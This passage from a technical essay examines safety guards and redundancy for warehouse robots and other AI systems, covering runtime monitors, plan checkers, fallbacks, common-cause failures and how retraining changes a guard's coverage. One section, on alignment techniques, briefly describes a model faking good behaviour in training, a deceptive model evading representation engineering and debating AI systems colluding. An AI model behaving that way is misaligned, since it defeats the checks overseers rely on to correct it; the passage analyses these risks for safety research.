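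The drawback is that something has to select the right guard. If an AI component did this from camera images, a mistake could apply the aisle guard at the dock. A floor marker, a clock and a light sensor are better suited to the job. Where no guard matches the conditions, the robot should slow down or stop, so the warehouse loses some working time to every gap in the guards' coverage.

Writing down the conditions is also hard. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a camera system that finds the runway to help an aircraft land. They defined its domain in numbers, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and a roll of no more than 10 degrees either way. Only about 64 percent of the 12,212 images in a public training set fell within these limits. If a team had trained a network on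 the whole set, the training conditions would not have matched those in the specification.

### Outputs that conventional software can check

Perception is hard to check because the guard has no list of who is really there. Much of the other AI in a warehouse produces plans, which a guard can compare with the company's records. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that traditional software can check the solutions to some tasks even when finding them takes AI.

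The reason is that finding a good plan usually takes far more work than checking one. There are about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways to assign 40 jobs to 40 robots, so a fleet manager cannot try them all and may use a learned model to choose. The checker has only one assignment to examine. It can confirm in milliseconds that every job appears exactly once, that each robot can carry its load and that each battery will last. The checks for the main kinds of plan are mostly arithmetic and look-up:

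| Plan | What the checker confirms |
|---|---|
| Schedule | No robot has two jobs at once, and no two robots occupy the same stretch of aisle at the same time |
| Load | The weight is within the limit, the heavy items are at the bottom and the load is balanced |
| Route | Each stretch connects to the next, and none is closed, one-way in the other direction or reserved for people |

The same checks work on a plan from a language model, provided the model writes it in a fixed format. Suppose a supervisor tells the system to clear the dock before the next truck arrives, and the language model returns a list of jobs, robots and times. The checker compares the list with the rules and rejects the plan if, for example, two robots would meet in a one-way aisle. It also returns the reason, so that the model can try again. After, say, three rejections, an ordinary scheduling program takes over with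 a slower plan that is known to be valid. The safety argument does not depend on how the language model produced its plan, just as it does not depend on how the complex controller works in Simplex.

A checker depends on the quality of its rules and records. If the database lists a 300-kilogram pallet at 30 kilograms, the checker will pass an overloaded robot. A plan can also satisfy every rule and still not be what the supervisor wanted, such as by clearing the wrong dock. Bloomfield and Rushby mention running several instances of the AI with slightly different inputs as a partial remedy for tasks that software cannot check directly. If rewording the request sends the robots to a different dock, a person should review the plan. A route that is clear at nine o'clock may have a picker in it a minute later, so each robot still needs a guard even after the plan has been checked.

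### How well guards for perception perform

Early results were poor. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested three guards for a small image classifier on 79 datasets with snow, noise, unknown objects and deliberate attacks. One guard examined the input image, another examined the values inside the network, and the third examined the network's confidence in its answer. Overall, the guards were no more accurate than random choice, though there were exceptions, such as the input guard doing well on traffic signs in heavy snow.

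The guards also lowered performance on ordinary images by rejecting correct answers. On German traffic signs, the classifier scored 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a guard, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They were slow too, taking up about 96 percent of the processing time in the tests that measured it.

Part of the trouble was that these guards looked for unfamiliar images, and a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. Dario and colleagues therefore separate three tasks: checking the operating conditions, checking whether the input resembles the training data, and looking for signs that the network has made a mistake. In their landing system, the first check compares the aircraft's position with the approved approach, the second measures image properties such as brightness and the amount of edge detail, and the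 third examines values inside the network. They then added fog, blur and noise to test images without changing the aircraft's recorded position. A guard that checks only the position cannot detect such damage, so the three tasks complement one another.

More recent guards try to detect mistakes directly. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) paired a standard person detector with a general-purpose image network. The guard learns how the two networks' internal descriptions normally match, and treats a mismatch as a warning that the detector has missed someone. On everyday photographs, the detector alone found 64.3 percent of the people. With the guard set to a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people in the images that the guard accepted. When three standard methods that look for unfamiliar images were used instead, the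 figure was only 65.1 to 65.5 percent.

The improvement is large, but the detector still missed more than one person in seven in the images the guard let through. The improvement was smaller in other conditions. The share of people detected rose from 66.1 to 71.4 percent on images of rain, snow and fog, and from 29.1 to 34.2 percent across six kinds of unusual image, including cartoons and tattoos, although the paper's conclusion gives about 85 percent for unfamiliar images too. A robot that applied this guard to 30 images a second would also average more than one false alarm a second, and would hardly move.

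Looking at several images in a row can help with both problems, because a person who was visible a moment ago should still be nearby. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a guard that follows objects over time. In one run, glare made the perception network miss a nearby pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames, and the guard raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking disappeared without leaving the area. The network failed its safety requirement without warning in 31 of 100 difficult runs, and the guard caught 29 of those failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs. Because these samples are small, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 79 to 99 percent, and the paper puts the upper limit for false alarms at 3.6 percent of runs. A guard of this type would not help with a picker whom the network never detected, because it needs at least one detection to start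 tracking.

*TRIM* (2026) applies the same idea inside a lidar-based detector, tracking how the network's activity changes from frame to frame. It distinguished missed objects from correct results better than an otherwise matched guard that used single frames. Because such a guard depends on the internal values of one network, engineers have to recheck it whenever they retrain that network, or its coverage may fall unnoticed.

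Coverage in the full sense is the share of hazardous situations that a guard both detects and resolves, and none of these figures measures it. If a guard detected 90 percent of the people an AI component missed, but did so too late in a third of those cases, its coverage would be 60 percent. Dario and colleagues at least measure how many dangerous images a guard rejects, how many it lets through and how many safe ones it wrongly rejects. For a warehouse, the same measurements would have to come from moving robots with real brakes.

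On present evidence, a learned guard deserves roughly the same modest credit for reducing risk that chemical engineers give an ordinary control system. A guard that misses 2 failures in 31 has a probability of failure on demand of about 0.06, which is about six times the 0.01 for the laser safety scanner in the earlier illustration.

### Whether stopping is safe

The guards described so far depend on the robot having a safe state to enter when they intervene. In a warehouse, it can usually just stop. But a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. Ferreira and colleagues found that camera-based systems mostly fall back on emergency braking or a human driver, and that handing over control can be hazardous when the driver has to react quickly. They consider safe fallbacks neglected compared with error detection.

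A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how a fallback can cause harm. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over as a fallback, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour before it stopped again with her underneath.

Pulling over was the wrong fallback here, although it is sensible after many minor collisions because it takes the car out of traffic. An engineering review for Cruise found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had lost track of the pedestrian. The software then chose its fallback using that mistaken picture of its surroundings, a weakness similar to that of a guard that reads the planner's local model. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software so that they would stay where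 they were after a collision of this type.

Staying still would have avoided dragging the pedestrian in San Francisco, but it is not always safe. A warehouse robot that stops with a wheel on someone's foot keeps hurting them, and one that stops in front of a fire exit creates a new hazard. Driving away could make the injury worse, as it did in San Francisco. A better fallback after any contact is to hold still, call for help and let staff release the brakes by hand, so that the next movement depends on a person who can see what is under the wheels.

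## Why separate layers fail for the same reason

A robot's camera network and its safety scanner can run on separate computers, use different software and still miss the same picker. Engineers call it a common cause failure when two or more layers fail for the same reason. McDermid and colleagues give a flood and a loss of cooling as typical causes. They use the related term "common mode failure" for systems that fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they run the same software.

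### What the layers of an AI system can share

An engineer can find a shared power supply by following the cables. Shared origins, such as two networks trained on the same photographs, are harder to find because they don't appear on a wiring diagram. The table lists causes that could each defeat two layers in the warehouse.

| Shared cause | How it could defeat two layers | A way to reduce the sharing |
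|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both networks learned from images with few crouching people | Collect separate images for the guard |
| Base model | Engineers adapted the main network and the guard from the same pretrained network | Use a guard without AI |
| Sensors | Glare blinds the one camera that feeds both layers | Give the guard a different type of sensor |
| Line of sight | Pallets hide a picker from every sensor on the robot | Add a ceiling camera |
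| Power | A drop in battery voltage restarts both computers | Fit brakes that close when the power fails |
| Network | A lost wireless link cuts off the ceiling camera and the remote stop button | Keep one stop function on the robot |
| Specification | Nobody wrote down that people sometimes lie on the floor to make repairs | Have a second team identify the hazards |
| Maintenance | A technician calibrates both sensors against the same bent target, or one update changes both layers | Service the layers separately |
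| Hard situations | A worker in dark clothes, half hidden in dim light, is difficult for any detector | Improve the lighting or slow the robots |

Carnegie Mellon University (2023) gives a similar list for conventional programs: common specifications, algorithms and platforms, cultural factors, and the intrinsic difficulty of the problem. Learned components can also share training data and base models. McDermid and colleagues expect two models trained on the same data to have similar limitations, even if they do not fail in identical ways. If a company fine-tunes one general-purpose model to do a job and fine-tunes it again to check the result, the original model's limitations could affect both versions. McDermid and colleagues have the same doubt about safety arguments that rely on one AI's assessment of another.

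### One flight plan stops two systems

On 28 August 2023 NATS, which runs air traffic control in the UK, could no longer process flight plans automatically. Its primary and backup systems were in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds. Both ran the same conventional software on the same type of hardware, and both stopped within about 20 seconds of receiving the same flight plan. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains what happened.

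The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, was valid. A European system had added waypoints, which are named positions along a route, before passing the plan to NATS. The NATS software identified the waypoint where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and then looked for an exit waypoint that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected the first two candidates because the European system had added them. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore placed the aircraft's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

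The primary system shut down to avoid sending wrong data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too. Restarting did not help, because the message system kept resending the plan. About four hours after the failure, the manufacturer's engineers worked out how to remove the plan from the queue.

Each system failed safely, and nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. But staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the software typically processed 800 in a busy hour, so NATS had to restrict flights. This affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million in total.

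The backup was mainly meant to cover hardware failures, and it could not correct a mistake that was in both copies from the start. NATS had specified that the software must cope with duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer's programmers left out the logic for this, and neither company's tests revealed the omission. The software had processed over 15 million flight plans before this combination of circumstances arose. That record was good evidence that the fault would rarely matter but no evidence that the backup would work when the primary system failed.

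NATS uses diverse software for its most safety-critical functions, such as radar and radio, and gave cost as the main reason for not using it here. It would have been cheaper to prevent the flight plan that stopped the primary system from reaching the backup. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have done this. NATS pointed out that the software could not tell whether one plan or many were at fault, so skipping a plan and carrying on also had risks.

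### The beta factor

The beta-factor model is a common way to allow for shared causes in a calculation. Engineers call each of the parallel systems a channel, and β (beta) is the share of a channel's failures that also disable the other channel. If each channel fails with probability p when called on, then:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp covers shared causes, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. In this illustration, each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and 5 percent of its failures have a shared cause. The formula gives 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 5 joint failures in 100,000 demands. An analyst who assumed independence would expect one in a million.

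| β | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Even a small β largely determines how often both channels fail together, so it should affect where a company spends its money. If engineers made both channels ten times more reliable but left β at 5 percent, joint failures would become about ten times rarer, not a hundred times. Adding a third channel exposed to the same shared causes would hardly help, because the 50 failures per million from those causes would remain. For a software mistake in two identical copies, as at NATS, β is effectively 100 percent.

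β is hard to estimate for a newly trained network, which has no equivalent of the decades of maintenance records that engineers can use for pumps and valves. A single value also hides differences between conditions, since two detectors might share few of their failures in a bright aisle but most of them at a dusty dock. Finally, β does not explain why two channels with no part in common would fail together.

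### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The best-known evidence on that question comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. The method assumes that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two US universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with one another. Each program was part of a missile defence system and had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each had to pass 200 acceptance tests before all 27 ran on the same million random inputs.

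Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave a wrong answer less than 1 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

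Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical methods and geometry, not the specification. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

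Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programming process had been casual and the testing inadequate. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. Their own experiment used six programs in six languages, and of the 82 faults they removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had also published neither failure rates nor a test of independence for their own experiment. A NASA team that included one of the critics had also found that programs did not fail independently when it tested 20 of them from four universities, written under a process close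 to the one the critics recommended.

The reply also compares single programs with groups of three that vote:

| Experiment | Programs | Test inputs | Failure rate, one program | Failure rate, three programs | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | About 18 times |
| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30 times |
| Kelly | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | About 1.4 times |

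The last row may understate the method's benefit because Kelly, another critic, may have chosen difficult inputs. The other two rows show a real benefit, but a much smaller one than independent failures would give. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the failure rate for three programs would have been about one in a million if failures were independent, instead of 40 in a million.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence. The critics could still be right that a stricter process reduces joint failures, since nobody had compared the two processes in a controlled experiment. Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small application and did not show that the method was useless.

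### How difficulty links independent designs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how programs written independently can fail in the same situations. Its model starts with all the programs that people might write for a given specification. For each situation x, the difficulty θ(x) is the share of those programs that would fail in it. The chance that a randomly chosen program fails in a randomly chosen situation is the average difficulty, E[θ].

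Now choose two programs independently. In one particular situation, the first fails with probability θ(x) and so does the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all situations gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step uses the definition of variance, which here measures how much difficulty differs between situations. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate only the squared average, and so would underestimate the probability of joint failure by the variance. Because variance cannot be negative, the true probability is never lower than the analyst's estimate. The two are equal only if every situation is equally difficult, which would mean that a crouching worker in dim light is no harder to detect than a standing one in a bright aisle.

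Suppose 1 percent of situations in the warehouse are hard. Each perception system misses the person in a hard situation with probability 0.1 and never misses anyone otherwise. The average difficulty is 0.01 × 0.1, so each system fails once in 1,000 situations. Both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or once in 10,000 situations, which is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent (one in a million). The variance in difficulty accounts for 99 of every 100 joint failures.

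This happens because if one system misses a person, the situation must be hard, and in a hard situation the other system has a 1 in 10 chance of missing the person too. The result is about the same as a β of 10 percent, even though the two systems share no components, training images or programmers.

Adding more versions can make failure more likely when the majority decides. If 60 percent of all possible versions fail in a given situation, a vote among three of them fails about 65 percent of the time. Voting helps only in situations where most versions are right. A guard that can stop the robot without a vote avoids this problem but causes more false alarms.

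### Choosing designs with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same pool, so that what is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two channels come from different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

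The covariance measures whether the same situations tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. This happens when method A fails mainly where method B does well, and the channels then fail together less often than independent channels would.

A camera and a lidar could come close to this. Glare interferes with the camera but not the lidar, while transparent plastic wrap may interfere more with the lidar. The next table keeps the earlier illustrative figures, so 1 percent of situations are hard for each channel, and each channel fails in a tenth of its hard situations. Only the overlap between the two sets of hard situations changes.

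| Share of A's hard situations that are also hard for B | Both fail | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 | Positive |
| One in ten | 1 in 100,000 | Positive |
| One in a hundred, as chance would give | 1 in a million | Zero |
| None | Never | Negative |

No real pair reaches the bottom row, because neither sensor can see through a stack of pallets and every channel has some failures outside its typical weak spots. Still, designers should look for channels with different weaknesses. The table shows that two mediocre channels of this kind can protect people better than two excellent ones that struggle under the same conditions.

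Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the faults in the 27 programs more closely and concluded that minor changes to the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures. Testing can make each version more reliable but also make the versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off. In the warehouse, engineers might retrain both networks on the same file of near misses. Each network would improve, but the situations missing from the file would remain hard for both.

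### Neural networks and language models

The difficulty model also applies to neural networks if possible training runs replace possible programmers. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend different training data, network designs and development tools, along with sensors from different manufacturers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that groups of perception networks are more reliable than their individual members. They add that new difficult cases seem to keep appearing as developers consider more of them, and doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels, as happened in the San Francisco collision.

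Diversity between networks can also change after engineers measure it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues trained a network to distinguish normal computer traffic from attacks, using 40 percent of about a million recorded sessions. They then retrained it with another 40 percent and tested both versions on 170,603 sessions that neither had seen. Accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 percent, but the retrained network misclassified 784 sessions that the first version had classified correctly.

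Those 784 sessions are less than half a percent of the test set, and for a network working alone the retraining was clearly worthwhile. When the network is one of two channels, it also matters which sessions they are. If a camera network previously detected the people that the lidar missed, and retraining made it miss them too, the pair could become less safe even as the camera network's average score improved. The project did not test this on a pair of sensors, but it found the same effect within groups of networks. Engineers who retrain one channel should therefore measure joint failures again as well as accuracy.

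The project also tried dividing the steering of a model car among several networks. One network classified the track ahead as straight or curved and sent the image to one of two specialist networks, which set the steering angle. Early results were much better than with a single network. However, the first network sometimes sent images to the wrong specialist, and since every image passed through it, its mistakes could undermine both specialists.

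Language models have revived interest in N-version programming by removing its main practical drawback, the cost of writing the same program several times. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun using these models to create many versions from one specification. But the versions are not necessarily diverse. Asking one model for 27 programs is like asking 27 programmers with the same education, and rewording the request seems to be the kind of minor change that Brilliant and colleagues found unpromising. Models from different companies may differ more, but they probably learned from many of the same textbooks and code libraries. A team that relies on such versions should run them on the same inputs and count how often they fail together, as Knight and Leveson did.

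### A channel that may contain no faults

There is one arrangement in which multiplication is legitimate. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a pair in which either channel can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complex and presumably has faults. Channel B is so simple, and its engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may have none at all. They show that:

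P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

If B is free of faults, it always works, so the system never fails. If B is imperfect, the worst case is that it fails every time A does. Under that assumption, the system fails only when A fails and B is imperfect.

A failure of A and the presence of a fault in B are independent in a way that failures of A and B are not, because whether B contains a fault does not depend on the situation. A hard situation makes A more likely to fail without changing the chance that B contains a fault. For illustration, if A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 percent chance that B contains a fault, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

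The bound still depends on the chance that a design is perfect, which no test can measure directly, so engineers have to judge it from the strength of their proofs and reviews. Their doubts about the two channels may also be connected, for example if both channels depend on the same uncertain specification. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues restate the bound and then consider a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", which is an easier claim to defend.

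In the warehouse, the stop function could be channel B, since it does little more than compare the distance to the nearest obstacle with the distance needed to stop. A perception network could not be channel B, because it will sometimes miss people. Even a stop function that meets its specification perfectly cannot react to a picker hidden from its scanner. Sensors and brakes also wear out, so the analyst has to add their failures separately.

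### Shared weaknesses in AI safety techniques

Developers of general-purpose AI also speak of defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether different techniques for making AI systems behave as intended would fail under the same conditions. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten cases if their failures coincided perfectly.

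Dung and Mai compare seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques have nearly the same weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three could fail if a model learns early to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is not much easier than producing one. Growing AI capabilities threaten them differently. Human raters cannot judge work far beyond their own skills, while the other two techniques could fail if capabilities jump between one generation of models and the next. Six of the seven techniques depend on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations.

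Some combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. This might expose a deceptive model, but it could fail if the two systems colluded. Representation engineering adjusts the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Collusion does not affect it, but a model that was already deceptive might evade it. Dung and Mai conclude that each technique covers most of the other's weaknesses, and they recommend more research on combining them.

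Dung and Mai ask the right question, and their argument about the three similar techniques is persuasive because all three adjust the same kind of model by similar means. The rest is less secure, because the entries in their comparison are judgements, not measurements, and their table marks iterated amplification as free of two weaknesses that their text attributes to it. Sharing a weakness also does not mean that two techniques will fail together. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception might fail on different models, while two with no listed weakness in common might still fail in the same hard situation. The comparison identifies possible shared causes but cannot give a value for β. Dung and Mai call the work exploratory, and it is most useful as a checklist.

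Several of these techniques also differ from the layers in a warehouse because they shape a single network. They are closer to successive treatments of one component than to separate barriers. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and other controls on a finished system, which are more like guards.

### How much credit diversity earns

*Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) found clear evidence that diversity improves reliability but no agreement on how much. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues estimate from experiments on conventional programs that a diverse pair fails, on average, 10 to 100 times less often than a single version, though a particular pair may do better or worse. For two learned perception channels, a tenfold improvement is a sensible upper limit to assume until someone has measured how often they fail together. Two copies of the same software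 should get no credit for protecting against software mistakes.

Teams cannot realistically justify a higher reliability claim by proving that channels fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need. Even showing with 95 percent confidence that two channels fail together no more than once in a million demands would take about three million demands without a joint failure. Testing the pair as a single system would take the same number, so having two channels does not shorten the test.

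Bloomfield and Rushby accept that tests can support limited confidence in independence and can reveal signs of dependence. The most informative test runs one channel on the cases the other has missed. Suppose a team collects 100 situations in which the main network missed a person, and the guard also misses the person in 12 of them. Adding the guard then reduces missed detections by a factor of about 8, or between 5 and 16 allowing for the small sample. This estimate holds only if the 100 situations resemble the misses that occur in real work.

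The same measurement would narrow the earlier estimate for the warehouse, which ranged from one accident in 100 years to one in 1,000. If tests showed that the planner missed half of the people whom the scanner missed, the calculation would become 10 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005, or one accident in 200 years. The planner would then only halve the accident rate, rather than cut it by the factor of ten that its own failure rate suggests.

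## How one layer changes the effectiveness of the next

Retraining one network can change how often it fails together with another, so a guard can become less effective even though nobody has changed it.

### Coverage depends on the controller

Few guards handle every hazard equally well, so a guard's overall coverage depends on the mix of hazards that reaches it. If hazards of type i arise fᵢ times a year and the guard resolves a share cᵢ of them, then:

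accidents per year = Σ fᵢ × (1 − cᵢ)

The controller (the planner and everything else that drives the robot) largely determines the frequencies. In this example, engineers retrain the controller and leave the guard unchanged.

| Type of hazard | Coverage | Hazards before | Accidents before | Hazards after | Accidents after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person standing in an open aisle | 99% | 90 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
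| Person stepping out from behind pallets | 50% | 10 | 5.0 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Total | | 100 | 5.9 | 22 | 6.1 |

Retraining the controller removes 78 of every 100 hazards, yet accidents rise slightly. The guard's overall coverage falls from 94 to 72 percent because most of the hazards removed are ones it would have handled anyway. An engineer who assumed coverage was still 94 percent would predict 1.3 accidents a year, about a fifth of the true figure.

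Accidents rise only because people stepping out from behind pallets become a hazard more often, perhaps because the retrained planner takes corners faster. If the number of these hazards had stayed at 10, accidents would have fallen to 5.1, even though coverage would still have dropped to about 75 percent. Lower coverage therefore does not prove greater danger. With an unchanged guard, accidents can increase only if some type of hazard becomes more common, provided each type is narrow enough that the guard works equally well against every hazard of that type.

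Bloomfield and Rushby write that guarded architectures can give strong assurance while assuming little about the AI. This is true of Simplex under the conditions its safety proof covers. But if a guard handles only some hazards, the assurance depends on an assumption about how often the AI will produce each type of hazard.

### A simulated car that became less safe with training

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a simulated city. A single neural network drove the car by turning sensor data directly into commands, and they saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. The guard, which used no AI, tracked objects with a separate lidar, estimated their speed relative to the car and triggered emergency braking when the car came too close to stop comfortably in time.

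Each version of the network attempted 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each, for a total of 2,400 trips. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other three doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

The team first ran every trip without the guard and recorded the network's actions. They then replayed the trip with the guard running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the team would have credited the guard with preventing a crash it had not detected.

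Training made the network much safer without the guard. In default traffic, its crash rate fell from 0.95 per kilometre for C1 to 0.29 for C5, while the guard's coverage fell from 76 to 57 percent. With the guard, the car's crash rate still fell over training, from 0.23 per kilometre to 0.12. The comparison between C5 and C2, an earlier version, is unfavourable to C5.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without guard, C2 | Same, C5 | Coverage, C2 | Same, C5 | Crashes per km with guard, C2 | Same, C5 |
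|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, C5 crashed less often than C2 without the guard but more often with it. With the guard, the difference in default traffic is small enough to come from rounding, but with twice the vehicles C5 crashed 18 percent more often than C2. Averaged over the four levels, the guarded crash rate was 0.154 per kilometre with C2 and 0.174 with C5. Applying the coverage measured with C2 to C5 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39 percent too low.

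These figures are weak evidence about real cars, since even C5 crashed about every 3.4 kilometres in default traffic. The five versions came from a single course of training, so the study cannot show how common the effect is. The simulation also let the guard prevent crashes but never cause one. In heavier traffic, the guard raised false alarms with C5 in about 0.8 percent of time steps, or one every 12 or 13 seconds on average at ten steps a second. A real car that braked so often would soon be hit from behind.

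Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, which is enough for their argument. They conclude that engineers must test the network and the guard together after every change to the network. This repeated testing is a lot of work because developers often retrain. It also removes one of the main advantages of a guard, which was that engineers could assess it once and reuse the result.

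### Evidence from other machines

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly. The closest later result comes from *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, in which Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm placing a small cube in a tray. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, used images from a low front camera to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. The team improved the arm's controller using the simulator's own record of success, so training did not reward the controller for attempts that only looked successful to the model.

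The share of attempts that succeeded rose from 66.8 to 97.0 percent. In one type of failure, a "hover", the arm still held the cube above the floor of the tray. The judge wrongly passed 31.1 percent of hovers before the improvement and 50.0 percent after it, because a larger share of the remaining hovers were below the tray's rim, which hid the gap from the camera. In a separate test, the judge passed 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of the 160 above it. The mix of cases can thus shift towards ones that are harder to judge, even within one type of failure.

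Even so, hovers became so rare that those the judge missed fell from 5.0 to 0.9 percent of all attempts. Guan and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that coverage can fall as a controller improves, but not that the whole system becomes less safe. Some of the fall in coverage also came from how they updated the controller, because refitting it to all its attempts, good and bad, had already raised the share of hovers the judge wrongly passed to 41.4 percent. They showed the main effect with one judge, one task and one camera view.

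Changes to the machine can have a similar effect. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle with a guard that keeps it further from each obstacle than its braking distance. The guard calculates that distance from the vehicle's mass, speed and braking force, so if the vehicle gets heavier or its brakes wear, an outdated guard will underestimate the distance. In the simulations, an outdated guard allowed collisions. Updating the guard prevented them, but the guard could then intervene more often.

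The proposed remedy is to link the guard to the engineering models of the vehicle, so that a recorded change in mass automatically updates the guard's settings. The learned controller is harder to update because nobody can calculate new network weights from a new mass, so the team has to check its behaviour and retrain it if necessary. The method also works only if someone records the change. In a warehouse, the records would show a heavier cart but might miss a slowly wearing brake.

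### How layers interfere with one another

Emergency stops are disruptive, so designers have good reason to help the planner avoid them. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tested simulated cars whose planner and guard exchange information. The guard used lane information from the AI to recognise that some supposed obstacles were outside the car's lane, so it often eased off the throttle instead of braking hard. The guard also sent its verified constraints to the planner. In one simulator, this gave the planner time to choose another path, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. In another, the planner chose a new path too late or not at all, and every run ended early.

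This kind of cooperation needs strict limits, because a wrong lane estimate could defeat both layers.

A planner that loses points for every guard alarm during training learns to avoid the situations that the guard detects. In the earlier illustration, it would learn to keep away from people in open aisles but would get much weaker feedback about people behind pallets, because the guard misses half of those cases. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether such training would reduce coverage further, but did not test this. If the guard instead corrects every mistake in training without penalizing the planner, the planner may learn to approach corners fast and rely on the guard to brake.

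A planner can also become more skilled than its guard allows for. It might learn to pass close to a rack safely at speed, while a cautious guard predicts a collision on each pass and brakes. Braking may then be more dangerous than the manoeuvre, particularly if another robot is following.

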